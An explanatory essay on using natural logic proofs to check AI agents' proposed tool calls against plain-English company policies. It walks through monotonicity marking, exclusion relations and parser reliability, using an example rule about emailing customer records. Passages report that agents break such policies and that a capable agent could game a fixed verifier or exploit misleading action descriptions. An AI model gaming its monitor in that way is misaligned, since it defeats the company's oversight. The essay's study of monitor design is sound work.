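# Can natural logic verify that AI actions satisfy constraints written in plain language?

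## The question, and what a check would have to prove

Natural logic is a family of proof systems whose formulas are sentences of ordinary language, or close to them. Given that poodles are dogs, a natural logic prover infers "every poodle barks" from "every dog barks" by replacing "dog" with "poodle", without first translating either sentence into symbols. Linguists and logicians built such systems to study how people reason, and later to let computers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Companies now give AI systems rules in plain English, and a natural logic proof could in principle show, before an AI system acts, whether the action would break a rule.

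### An agent, a policy and a gate

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as an email program or a database. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) represents a call as a pair (t, a), where t is the tool, such as an email sender, and a holds its arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment.

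A *policy* is a set of rules in ordinary language that an agent must keep to. Take a company assistant whose policy has three:

- "Never send customer records to anyone outside the company."
- "Do not delete a file without the owner's approval."
- "Every refund over $500 must be approved by a manager."

A *proposed action* is a step, usually a tool call, that an agent has put forward but the system around it can still stop. Here the assistant proposes to email two customers' invoices to an outside auditor.

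Most people would see no danger in that email. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) separates safety from policy compliance because harmless conduct may still break a rule that applies only to a particular task, trade or employer. Agents do break such rules. The paper cites ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that work on websites, which found a significant gap between the tasks agents completed and those they completed within the rules.

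Something has to check the email before it is sent. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), this is done by a reference monitor, a component that intercepts each action before execution, evaluates the policy and blocks the action if the policy's conditions do not hold. To give the monitor a way to judge actions, engineers can translate the policy into a formal language, as in *LEANGUARD* (2026), where compiled rules in the proof language Lean check each call. They can also ask a second language model, which in *PolicyGuard* (2026) answers PASS or BLOCK. Natural logic would be another method. Engineers would state the action as a sentence and look for a proof that connects it to the rule.

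The *action description* is the sentence that states what a proposed action does. For the email, it might be "The assistant emails two customers' invoices to an outside auditor." The tool call itself may contain only an address and a file name, so writing the description can require facts about the company, such as whether the address belongs to an outsider and whether the file holds customer records. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* concerns cases where such facts are missing from everything the agent has read, so a model judging from the conversation alone cannot reliably detect the violation. A prover has the same problem, because it cannot soundly derive that customer records are leaving the company from "The assistant emails a file to J. Meyer." A file's history can also matter. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, permission may depend on the information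 behind an action, however many steps back, so a spreadsheet that the assistant compiled from invoices might need the same treatment as the invoices. A natural logic proof takes the description as given, so the description's accuracy has to be checked separately.

### Entailment, contradiction and proof

One sentence *entails* another when the second must be true if the first is. For example, the description of the email entails "The assistant emails an auditor." Two sentences *contradict* each other when they cannot both be true, like the description and "The assistant emails nobody." A checker returns *neutral* when it finds neither relation, as it should for the description and "A manager has approved the email."

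Researchers call the task of sorting sentence pairs under these three labels natural language inference (NLI). Their standard is often looser than the definitions above. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) describes the task as deciding whether one sentence "can reasonably be inferred" from another. That standard is good enough for a search engine but risky for a gate, because a reasonable inference can still be false.

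"Never send customer records to anyone outside the company" is a command, which is neither true nor false, so it must first become a statement about an obedient assistant, "The assistant sends no customer records to anyone outside the company." The action description contradicts this statement if emailing is a way of sending, invoices are customer records and an outside auditor is someone outside the company. The description is neutral toward the rule about deletion, because a sentence about an email leaves open what else the assistant does. The check has to prove a contradiction with at least one rule to justify blocking the email, and it has to prove that the email breaks none of the three rules to certify it as allowed. A neutral verdict proves neither, so the company has to decide what happens by default.

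What follows from some premises is one matter, and what a system can prove from them is another. The logician Larry Moss (2025), in *Natural Logic*, shows the difference on a very small logic, whose only sentences have the form "All p are q", with nouns for p and q. A model assigns a set of things to each noun, and "All p are q" is true in the model if the set for p lies inside the set for q. Premises Γ entail a sentence φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every model that makes all of Γ true. Provability, written Γ ⊢ φ, makes no mention of models. It means that a chain of steps leads from Γ to φ by two rules:

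- All p are p.
- From "All p are n" and "All n are q", infer "All p are q".

From "All invoices are customer records" and "All customer records are confidential documents", the second rule yields "All invoices are confidential documents."

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves follows from the premises (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ). These two rules are sound because every set is inside itself, and a set inside a second set is also inside any set that contains the second. They therefore cannot take the two premises about invoices and prove "All customer records are invoices," which does not follow from them. A system is *complete* if it can prove everything that follows from the premises (if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ). A complete system can therefore prove from the same two premises that all invoices are confidential documents.

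Moss proves completeness for the small logic in a few lines. Suppose that Γ entails "All p are q". Moss builds a model whose things are the nouns, and lets each noun v stand for the set of all nouns u such that Γ ⊢ All u are v. The second rule guarantees that every premise in Γ is true in this model. Since Γ entails "All p are q", the set for p must lie inside the set for q. The first rule puts p into its own set, so p is also in the set for q, which by definition means that Γ ⊢ All p are q.

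The theorem covers only sentences of one form. The rule about customer records needs a richer logic because it has a verb, a negation and a recipient. Moss describes a range of these logics, with verbs, relative clauses and negated nouns, and wants each to be decidable, meaning that some procedure always halts with a correct yes or no. First-order logic, the standard modern logic of "all" and "some", has no such procedure. Decidability is useful for a monitor that holds an email until it has an answer, because the check will always finish, but for some of the richer logics the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

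Even if a prover's rules are sound, the prover can make mistakes when it parses a sentence or looks up how the words are related. Researchers therefore measure its precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right. If a checker flags ten emails as violations and nine of them are, its precision is 90 percent. Low precision would annoy the company's staff with false alarms. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds, and low recall would let customer records leak. If eighteen emails broke a rule, the same checker caught nine of them, so its recall is 50 percent.

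### From the syllogism to the theorem prover

The inference about invoices is a syllogism. Logicians have known since Aristotle's time that many entailments come from replacing one predicate with another (Icard and Moss, 2014, *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*). The medieval scholastics studied where such a replacement is valid. According to van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, their doctrine of distribution covered both replacing a specific term with a more general one and the reverse, even inside sentences such as "Someone loves every human."

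Logic teachers later used an example of Augustus De Morgan's to argue that this tradition had failed: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. First-order logic proves this easily, and the older logic supposedly could not. Van Benthem calls the story historically false, since the scholastics had analysed this kind of step, in which "animal" replaces "horse". But he grants that they never found a good general account of sentences with several quantifiers.

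In 1970 the linguist George Lakoff called for a "natural logic" that would capture every valid inference people can make in their own languages. Johan van Benthem turned the idea into a programme in the 1980s, with separate modules of reasoning that operate directly on the surface form of sentences. In the same line of work, Víctor Sánchez Valencia's monotonicity calculus of 1991 marks the positions in a parsed sentence where a more general or a more specific word may go. It can explain why "Nobody can enter without a valid passport", a rule much like the assistant's, entails "Nobody can enter without a passport." But it could not derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat", because it could not express that cats and poodles exclude each other. MacCartney and Manning added relations of exclusion. Moss and his collaborators have since proved completeness for many small logics and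 built working provers. The field has also drawn closer to machine learning, and the 2026 NALOMA workshop promotes hybrids of symbolic methods and neural networks.

### What makes it attractive for policies

The usual way to prove something about English sentences is to translate them into a formal language first. MacCartney and Manning list idioms, ellipsis, paraphrase, ambiguity and vagueness as obstacles. They cite a 2005 system that translated sentences into first-order logic and found proofs for fewer than 4 percent of the problems in a standard test set. That result explains why natural logicians chose a different approach, but it predates today's language models, which can do the translating, so it is little evidence of how well translation works now.

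A prover that keeps the words of a sentence still needs its grammar. In van Benthem's example "Johan harmed no men and ladies", what follows about the ladies depends on whether "no" applies to them. Van Benthem admits that the monotonicity calculus analyses more of a sentence than everyday reasoning seems to require.

The other attraction is that the proof uses the policy's own words. For the email, it could read: "The assistant emails two customers' invoices to an outside auditor. So it sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor. So it sends customer records to an outside auditor. So it sends customer records to someone outside the company." The rule forbids this. A manager with no training in logic can follow each step, and can object to the third sentence if the company does not count invoices as customer records.

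Existing provers come close to this. *LangPro* (Abzianidze, 2017) presents a theorem prover from a tradition in which formulas are meant to be "as close as possible to linguistic expressions". The prover looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and counts the conclusion as proved if every attempt leads to a contradiction. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) gives a proof that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". The proof's lines are terms of the lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions, so somebody would have to turn them back into English before a manager could use them.

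### The nearest proposals in AI safety

Two proposals in AI safety come close to such a check. One is a post by Paul Bricman from about 2022 on "ideological inference engines", listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Deontology* page, which covers rule-based ethics. Each engine has a written charter of human values, an algorithm that extends the charter with new sentences, and an "entailment verifier" that estimates how well a possible behaviour fits the charter. In one version, the engine first describes the behaviour or its likely outcome, then measures how far the charter supports that description, which is nearly the same as comparing an action description with a policy.

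Bricman, though, uses trained NLI models or language models to make the comparison, and they return a degree of support without a proof. He wants to use this to rank behaviours and as a training signal in place of human feedback. He also expects that an agent will learn to game any fixed charter and verifier as it becomes more capable. He proposes to keep extending the charter, but concedes that the verifier, which doesn't change, remains open to attack. Replacing the verifier with a sound prover would rule out invalid steps, but a capable agent could still exploit a misleading action description or a gap in the prover's vocabulary.

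*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks for much more: a quantitative guarantee that an AI system is safe. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides "an auditable proof certificate" that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, and level 10 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure and a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check. The paper grades specifications separately, from 0 to 7, and puts natural language at level 2, assuming that a black-box AI system interprets it. Natural logic doesn't fit anywhere on the specification scale because it would leave the specification in English but interpret it by explicit rules.

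A natural logic proof would meet only part of the demand, because it relates two sentences and has no model of the world. It cannot predict what the auditor will do with the invoices. Dalrymple and colleagues also weaken the argument from readability by noting that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof without anyone having to understand it. They are right about the proof's steps, but no proof checker can find out whether the company meant invoices to count as customer records. The company's own staff can reject that premise if it is written in plain English.

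No published system appears to run a natural logic prover on the policies of AI agents. Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found none. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) classifies 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. Thirteen are based on temporal logic, which deals with the order of events, and none on natural logic. That count agrees with the direct searches, but alone it would be weak evidence, because none of the survey's eight main search strings mentions natural logic and a repeat of the search found ten eligible papers that the first round had missed.

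The evidence on how well natural logic works is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from sentence pairs about everyday scenes. In a typical example from Moss, a prover must decide whether "A schoolgirl with a black bag is on a crowded train" contradicts "No schoolgirl is on a crowded train." A prover that gets this right can handle "a" and "no", which it would also need to do to check the rule about customer records. Such examples do not test whether it can handle approvals, dollar thresholds or tool calls.

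## How positions in a sentence license more general or more specific words

An assistant that emails customer records emails records, so the more general term can replace the more specific one. Under "no", only the reverse replacement is valid. An assistant that emails no records emails no customer records, but one that emails no customer records may still email other records. The monotonicity calculus uses the grammar of a sentence to determine which replacement is valid at each word. The check on the assistant's email depends on this, because the policy forbids sending "customer records" and the action description mentions "invoices".

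### An order on meanings

The calculus starts from an order. For nouns and verb phrases, x ≤ y means that everything that is x is also y, so "invoice" ≤ "document" and "emails a file" ≤ "sends a file". For sentences, x ≤ y means that x entails y. The order only has to satisfy the two rules of Moss's small logic, with "x ≤ y" in place of "All x are y".

Many words act as functions on such meanings. "Some", for example, takes a noun and a verb phrase and returns a sentence. A function f is *increasing* (monotone) if x ≤ y guarantees f(x) ≤ f(y), and *decreasing* (antitone) if x ≤ y guarantees f(y) ≤ f(x).

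Icard and Moss illustrate the idea with arithmetic. One can tell that −(7 + 2⁻⁴) is larger than −(7 + 2⁻³) without computing either. Since 3 < 4, −4 < −3. Powers of two increase with the exponent, so 2⁻⁴ < 2⁻³, and adding 7 preserves the order. The outer minus sign reverses it again, so −(7 + 2⁻³) < −(7 + 2⁻⁴). Inference with sentences works the same way, and words such as "no" and "without" reverse order as the minus sign does.

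### Deriving the directions

Let the noun A and the predicate B stand for sets. "Every A is B" is true when A lies inside B. Any set inside A then also lies inside B, so "every" is decreasing in its first position. For example, "Every invoice is confidential" entails "Every unpaid invoice is confidential". Any set that contains B also contains A, so "every" is increasing in its second position.

"Some A is B" is true when A and B share a member. Enlarging either set cannot remove that member, so both positions are upward. "No A is B" is true when A and B share no member. Shrinking either set cannot create a shared member, so both positions are downward.

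"Not" swaps true and false. If p entails q, then "not q" entails "not p", because p cannot be true when q is false. Putting "not" in front of "every" therefore reverses both of its directions.

"Most" allows neither more specific nor more general words in its first position. Suppose a company has ten invoices and six are late, so "Most invoices are late" is true. If the four punctual invoices are the large ones, "Most large invoices are late" is false, so "invoices" cannot be replaced with a more specific term. If the company also has a hundred contracts, none of them late, "Most documents are late" is false, so a more general term fails too. The second position is upward as usual, because "Most invoices are late" implies "Most invoices are late or disputed". In *Monotonicity Calculus*, Moss (2017) accordingly puts an upward arrow on "dance" in "Most bears dance" and no arrow on "bears".

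With ↑ for upward, ↓ for downward and = for neither, the common determiners come out as follows:

| Determiner | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| every | ↓ | ↑ |
| some, at least n | ↑ | ↑ |
| no, at most n | ↓ | ↓ |
| not every | ↑ | ↓ |
| most | = | ↑ |
| exactly n | = | = |

### Two reversals cancel

The policy's second rule, restated for the assistant, is "The assistant deletes no file without the owner's approval." The owner's approval is a kind of approval. "Without" reverses the order, because anyone who acts without any approval also acts without the owner's. "No" reverses it again, so the rule entails "The assistant deletes no file without approval." "The owner's approval" is therefore in an upward position despite the two negative words, and it can't be replaced with the more specific "the owner's written approval." A checker that made this replacement would block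 a deletion that the owner had approved by phone.

Phrases with numbers can also be more general or more specific. Icard and Moss infer from "Every play that lasts more than 2 hours is too long" that every play of more than 6 hours is too long. Similarly, a refund over $600 is a refund over $500, and "every" is decreasing in its first position, so a rule that requires approval for every refund over $500 also requires it for every refund over $600.

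When functions are nested, the direction at a word is the product of the values of all the functions above it, where an increasing function counts as +1, a decreasing one as −1, and one with no known direction as 0. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) gives an example with three reversals: "No student refused to dance without shoes." The product for "shoes" is −1, so the sentence entails "No student refused to dance without running shoes." A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The first position of "most" has the value 0, so no word inside it can be replaced by this rule, however many reversals surround it.

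### From a parse tree to arrows

A program needs a parse to determine which words stand above which. Categorial grammar suits this because it already treats words as functions. Each word has a category that specifies what it combines with. "Every" has the category np/n, so it takes a noun (n) on its right and yields a noun phrase (np). "Ran" has the category s\np, so it takes a noun phrase on its left and yields a sentence (s). Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) adds further ways to combine functions, which a parser needs for phrases such as "cat that Fido chased", where the object of "chased" is not in its usual place.

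Polarity marking adds to each function the sign of its effect on its argument. The basic algorithm, which van Benthem proposed in 1986, then works from the whole sentence down to the words:

1. Label the sentence ↑.
2. Wherever a phrase splits into a function and its argument, give the function the phrase's label.
3. Give the argument the phrase's label if the function is increasing, the opposite label if it is decreasing, and = if its direction is unknown.
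4. Repeat until every word has a label.

For "Every cat that Fido chased ran", the result is every↑ cat↓ that↓ Fido↓ chased↓ ran↑. The phrase "cat that Fido chased" is the argument of "every", so the phrase and each word in it get a downward arrow. Marking the phrase is useful because many replacements swap whole phrases.

### Marking the rule about customer records

Stated for all agents, the first rule of the policy is "No agent sends customer records to anyone outside the company." Marked by hand with this algorithm, it reads:

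No↑ agent↓ sends↓ customer↓ records↓ to↓ anyone↓ outside↓ the= company=

"No" is the topmost function and keeps the sentence's label. It is decreasing in both positions, so "agent" and the whole verb phrase get downward arrows. "Customer records" here means "some customer records" and "anyone" means "someone", and neither reverses the arrows. The last two words get = because "outside" has no recorded direction for its object. This is cautious, since = permits no replacements and therefore no false ones. To allow more replacements, engineers could order organisations by which is part of which. "Outside" would then be decreasing, and the rule would also cover anyone outside the company's parent group.

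To show that the rule forbids sending two customers' invoices to an outside auditor, a prover needs three order facts:

- two customers' invoices ≤ invoices of customers
- invoices of customers ≤ customer records
- outside auditor ≤ person outside the company

The derivation has five lines:

1. Two customers' invoices ≤ customer records, from the first two facts.
2. "Sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor" ≤ "sends customer records to an outside auditor", because "sends" is increasing in the thing sent.
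3. "Sends customer records to an outside auditor" ≤ "sends customer records to someone outside the company", because "sends" is increasing in the recipient.
4. "Sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor" ≤ "sends customer records to someone outside the company", from lines 2 and 3.
5. "No agent sends customer records to anyone outside the company" ≤ "No agent sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor", because "no" is decreasing in its second position.

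By line 5, the rule entails the narrower prohibition. To apply it to the email, the prover also needs "emails" ≤ "sends", the fact that the assistant is an agent, and a way to show by exclusion that an actual sending conflicts with "no agent sends".

The derivation depends on reading "anyone" correctly. After "no" it means "someone", while in "Anyone may enter" it means "everyone". *An Automatic Monotonicity Annotation Tool Based on CCG Trees*, by Hu and Moss (2020), compares two programs that mark polarity, their own ccg2mono and the older NatLog, which is part of Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit. NatLog always treats "any" as "every", and ccg2mono always treats it as "some". If NatLog handled "anyone" in the same way, the rule would forbid only sending records to everybody outside the company, and line 5 would not follow. ccg2mono's reading is right for this rule, but it is dangerous in a sentence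 like "Any manager may approve a refund". It puts "manager" in an upward position, so a prover could conclude that any employee may approve a refund.

*MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a prover that takes some order facts from WordNet, a lexical database, and others from grammar, where an adjective with a noun is ≤ the noun alone, and a verb phrase with a prepositional phrase is ≤ the verb phrase alone. The prover also derives x ≤ y from any premise of the form "Every x is a y". Such premises are the best source for a policy, because the company can write "Every customer invoice is a customer record" once and keep it with the policy.

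Not every general order fact is safe to use. "Former employee" ≤ "employee" is false, and a prover that used it could treat a former employee as someone inside the company. Kim, Juvekar and colleagues use a list of such adjectives to exclude these false facts in *A (Mostly) Symbolic System for Monotonic Inference with Unscoped Episodic Logical Forms*. MonaLog's built-in facts also include every ≤ some, which fails if the noun applies to nothing. In a week without refunds over $500, "Every refund over $500 has a manager's approval" is true under the definition above, but "Some refund over $500 has a manager's approval" is false.

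### What the theorems guarantee

Icard and Moss state the calculus as five rules:

- t ≤ t.
- From t ≤ u and u ≤ v, infer t ≤ v.
- From u ≤ v, infer that an expression with u in an upward position is ≤ the same expression with v in its place.
- From u ≤ v, infer that an expression with v in a downward position is ≤ the same expression with u in its place.
- From s ≤ t, where s and t are functions, infer s(u) ≤ t(u).

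They first prove that the marking is sound, meaning that a word marked ↑ is in an increasing position and a word marked ↓ is in a decreasing one. The soundness of the calculus follows from this. The theorem covers expressions built by applying functions with known signs to arguments. The derivation about the invoices is built this way, so line 5 must be true if the order facts are true and the signs are right.

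Completeness has been harder to prove. Icard, Moss and Tune (2017), in *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness*, give a proof for a larger calculus with variables, over a broad class of models in which a domain of functions need not contain every function. They also show that, for expressions in a standard simplified form, a variable occurs only in upward positions exactly when the expression is increasing in every model, so the marking misses no direction that the signs alone guarantee. Moss and Icard (2022), in *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, reported an error in the 2017 paper that they planned to correct in a follow-up, but they still treated completeness for the broad class as known.

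The intended models are the "full" ones, which contain all functions. For these, Moss and Icard prove completeness only without variables, with several extra rules, and if any two elements of a basic domain have an element above both and an element below both. An earlier abstract by Icard and Moss, *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions*, already assumed this condition. They believe the five rules are complete without it but have not proved this. They show that the logic is incomplete when it includes variables and a substitution rule.

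The condition excludes the most common model of English because the basic things in that model are individuals, which have no order. Two employees, for example, are not ordered relative to each other, and nothing lies above both. A model whose basic things are predicates meets the condition, because the predicate true of nothing lies below all others and the predicate true of everything lies above all others.

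Even a complete monotonicity calculus would miss many valid English inferences, because it uses only the directions of "every" and "not", not their full meanings. Icard and Moss point out that their calculus cannot infer "Someone does not cry" from "Not everyone cries", or infer from "Pat is a clarinetist" that everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat. Because of the first gap, a gate could not infer "Some refund lacks a manager's approval" from "Not every refund has a manager's approval". Such gaps produce neutral verdicts where a violation may exist, but they cannot produce a false proof of a violation. Soundness is therefore more important than completeness for a monitor that blocks actions based on proofs.

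### ccg2mono and Udep2Mono

Two public programs put the arrows on English sentences. The first, ccg2mono, takes a CCG parse and computes the signs of the functions from the words up to the whole sentence. It then assigns the arrows from the sentence back down to the words. A hand-written lexicon supplies the signs for quantifiers and words such as "without".

Chen and Gao's Udep2Mono starts from a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation, such as subject, object or determiner. The program turns the parse into a tree with two branches at each node and applies a hand-written rule for each relation. For example, the rule for objects flips the arrows on the object if the verb is on a list of reversing verbs.

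Chen and Gao compared the programs on 56 sentences that Hu and Moss had written to test ccg2mono. Udep2Mono marked 96.5 percent of the words correctly, ccg2mono 76.0 percent and NatLog 69.9 percent. A single wrong arrow can invalidate a proof, so the results for whole sentences matter more. Udep2Mono got every arrow right in 49 of the 56 sentences and ccg2mono in 25. However, the sentences are short and cover quantifiers and conditionals, not company rules. All three programs had trouble with bare numbers, because "two biscuits" can mean exactly two or at least two.

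Moss agreed in September 2025 that Udep2Mono performs better. He said its parses are better and that ccg2mono misses some arrows, such as the downward one on "dance" in "John refused to dance". The record on "refuse" is mixed, since Hu and Moss had listed it as a reversing verb in ccg2mono's lexicon and reported correct marking. Chen and Gao found the same kind of error with "forgot". Such errors lose valid inferences and can also allow invalid ones. If "email" in "The assistant refused to email the invoices" has an upward arrow, a prover may conclude that the assistant refused to send the invoices, when it may have uploaded them to a shared folder.

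Moss objects that Udep2Mono's grammar has no connection to formal semantics, so nobody can prove soundness results for it as they can for ccg2mono. In a CCG tree, each category corresponds to a type of function, and the arrows follow from the types. A dependency tree shows that "records" is the object of "sends", but not what either word contributes to the meaning of the phrase. The rules in Udep2Mono may well be correct, but the evidence for them is a test on 56 sentences. A company would have to choose between ccg2mono, which has a soundness theorem but got fewer than half of the sentences right, and Udep2Mono, which is more accurate but has no such theorem.

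### When the parse is wrong

The theorem behind ccg2mono also assumes that the parse tree is correct. If the tree is wrong, the prover can produce a valid proof based on a misreading of the company's sentence. In Hu and Moss's test, the CCG parser misparsed 11 of 55 sentences, and the dependency parser that NatLog uses misparsed 9. Hu and Moss note that a bad parse is unlikely to lead to correct arrows.

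Some parse errors only make the prover miss a violation. A parser might attach "outside the company" to "sends" instead of "anyone", so the rule would seem to be about sending done outside the company. The proof about the auditor would then fail, and the email would get a neutral verdict. In a test on 74 problems about quantifiers, Kim and colleagues found that their prover never wrongly reported an entailment or contradiction, but parser errors made it miss all five contradictions.

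Other errors create false proofs. For "The market is not impossible to navigate", ccg2mono put a downward arrow on every word, and Chen and Gao blame its parser for mistakes of this kind. With that marking, a prover could conclude that the market is not impossible to navigate blindfolded. Ambiguity can also lead to a false proof, even if the parser makes no mistake. "All agents may not delete files" can mean that no agent may or that some agents may not. On the first reading, "agents" is in a downward position, so the rule covers billing agents. On the second, it is in an upward position, so the rule might not cover them. Kim and colleagues' prover computes one such reading and treats it as correct.

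Neither marker gives a warning in these cases. Chen and Gao say their algorithm never fails, meaning that it always returns a full set of arrows. It does so even for a bad parse. Since rules seldom change, a company can have someone check the arrows on each policy rule before the monitor goes into use. It cannot do this for the action descriptions, because a new one arrives with every tool call.

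## Exclusion, edits and joins: how a full proof is built

The monotonicity calculus can narrow the policy's first rule to "No agent sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor." To block the email, the prover must still show that this sentence and the action description cannot both be true. The calculus cannot do that because its only relation is ≤.

For the same reason, it cannot infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". It could infer this from "Stimpy is not a dog", but it has no step from "is a cat" to "is not a dog". Office rules depend on many such steps, for example from "rejected" to "not approved".

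MacCartney and Manning add the missing relations and a new way to build proofs. Their method edits the first sentence into the second, one phrase at a time, and tracks how each new version relates to the original.

### Seven relations

Two sets x and y divide a universe U into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns. In nine of them, x or y is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning drop these nine because people rarely use words that apply to nothing or to everything. Seven relations remain:

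| Relation of x to y | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | x = y | "staff member" and "employee" |
| forward entailment | x ⊂ y | "invoice" and "document" |
| reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | "document" and "invoice" |
| negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "paid" and "not paid" |
| alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | "approved" and "rejected" |
| cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "over $100" and "at most $500" |
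| independence | all other cases | "invoice" and "confidential" |

"Approved" and "rejected" are in alternation because a refund cannot be both but may be neither, such as when it is pending. "Over $100" and "at most $500" are in the cover relation because every amount fits at least one of them, and $300 fits both. Few pairs of ordinary words are in this relation, but the system needs it because "not" turns alternation into cover.

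The definitions also apply to sentences if each sentence stands for the set of situations in which it is true. Two sentences are in alternation if they cannot both be true but can both be false. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) maps the seven relations to the three NLI labels. It treats equivalence and forward entailment as entailment, negation and alternation as contradiction, and the other three as neutral.

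WordNet can supply many of the relations between words. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, suggests defaults for the rest. If two common nouns are not synonyms and neither is more general than the other, he usually puts them in alternation, even if they are as unrelated as "battle" and "chalk". This default is unsafe in an office, where many nouns name roles that one person can hold at the same time. A prover could conclude from "J. Meyer is an auditor" that J. Meyer is not a contractor. MacCartney also puts two names in alternation unless they refer to the same thing, so a prover that treats email addresses as names could take one person's two addresses for two people. A company should therefore make independence the default and list the exclusions it is sure of.

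### From words to sentences

Projection determines how a relation between two words carries over to the sentences that contain them. MacCartney and Manning give these rules for four common words, where "first" and "second" refer to the positions of the noun and the predicate:

| Relation between the words | not | some (both positions) | no (both positions) | every (first) | every (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
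| forward entailment | reverse | forward | reverse | reverse | forward |
| reverse entailment | forward | reverse | forward | forward | reverse |
| negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| alternation | cover | independence | independence | independence | alternation |
| cover | alternation | cover | alternation | alternation | independence |

None of these words changes equivalence or independence. The first two rows restate the upward and downward arrows of the monotonicity calculus, and the other three are new.

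The row for alternation shows that these words affect exclusion differently. "Every refund was approved" and "Every refund was rejected" cannot both be true if there is at least one refund, so "every" preserves the exclusion. "Some refund was approved" and "Some refund was rejected" can both be true, since they may concern different refunds. "No refund was approved" and "No refund was rejected" are both true when all refunds are pending. "Not" turns alternation into cover. Nothing is both approved and rejected, so everything is either not approved or not rejected, and a pending refund is both.

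Most verbs also block exclusion. No document is both an invoice and a contract, but an assistant can email one of each, so "emails an invoice" and "emails a contract" are independent. Exclusion survives only with verbs and similar phrases that allow a single object. MacCartney and Manning's example is "is married to", which keeps "is married to a German" and "is married to an Italian" in alternation. "Belongs to" might work the same way if every file has exactly one owner. Someone has to decide this for each verb, and a mistake can create a false proof. If the lexicon wrongly treated "sends the file to" as allowing a single recipient, a prover would derive from "the assistant sent the file to Ana" that it had not sent the file to Ben.

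### Joining the relations

A proof with several edits also needs a rule for combining their results. If relation R holds between x and y, and S holds between y and z, the join of R and S is the relation that then holds between x and z. For example, "approved" is in alternation with "rejected", and "rejected" is in negation with "not rejected". Everything approved is therefore not rejected, so alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment.

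In this table, the row gives the first relation and the column the second:

| | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **forward** | forward | – | alternation | alternation | – |
| **reverse** | – | reverse | cover | – | cover |
| **negation** | cover | alternation | equivalence | reverse | forward |
| **alternation** | – | alternation | forward | – | forward |
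| **cover** | cover | – | reverse | reverse | – |

A dash means that several relations remain possible. Joining a relation with equivalence leaves it unchanged. Once a chain includes independence, no later join can restore a definite verdict.

### A complete proof about the email

The method has four steps:

1. Align the two sentences and list the edits that turn the first into the second. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word or phrase.
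2. Assign each edit a relation at the level of words. For a replacement, this is the relation between the old phrase and the new one. Deleting an ordinary modifier gives forward entailment, inserting one gives reverse entailment, and inserting or deleting "not" gives negation.
3. Project the relation through the words above the edit, up to the whole sentence.
4. Join the result with the relation that the earlier edits have produced.

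Three edits turn "Stimpy is a cat" into "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation, and alternation joined with negation is forward entailment. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives reverse entailment, which "not" turns into forward entailment. Joining two forward entailments gives forward entailment, so the first sentence entails the last.

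The same method can compare the action description, "The assistant emails two customers' invoices to an outside auditor", with the first rule, written as "The assistant does not send customer records to anyone outside the company."

| Edit | Sentence after the edit | Projected relation | Joined so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "emails" → "sends" | The assistant sends two customers' invoices to an outside auditor. | forward | forward |
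| "two customers' invoices" → "customer records" | The assistant sends customer records to an outside auditor. | forward | forward |
| "an outside auditor" → "someone outside the company" | The assistant sends customer records to someone outside the company. | forward | forward |
| insert "not" | The assistant does not send customer records to anyone outside the company. | negation | alternation |

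(The last edit also changes "someone" to "anyone", which means the same after "not".) The first three edits show that the description entails that the assistant sends customer records to an outsider. The fourth negates that statement, and forward entailment joined with negation gives alternation. The description therefore contradicts the rule, which is a reason for the monitor to block the email. The relation is alternation rather than negation because both sentences would be false if the assistant sent some other customer record to a supplier.

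The proof fails if a single word relation is missing. Without the fact that customers' invoices are customer records, the prover assigns independence to the second edit, and the verdict is neutral regardless of the other three.

### "Refused to", "failed to" and "managed to"

A sentence about what an agent did often contains a verb that settles whether the action took place. An assistant that managed to delete a file deleted it, and one that refused to delete it did not. Linguists call such verbs implicatives. MacCartney and Manning adopt a classification by Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, who ask what each verb implies when affirmed and when negated. They then translate each class into the relation that results from deleting the verb:

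| Phrase | If affirmed, the action | If negated, the action | Relation from deleting the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| managed to | happened | did not happen | equivalence |
| was forced to | happened | may have happened | forward entailment |
| was permitted to | may have happened | did not happen | reverse entailment |
| failed to | did not happen | happened | negation |
| refused to | did not happen | may have happened | alternation |
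| hesitated to | may have happened | happened | cover |
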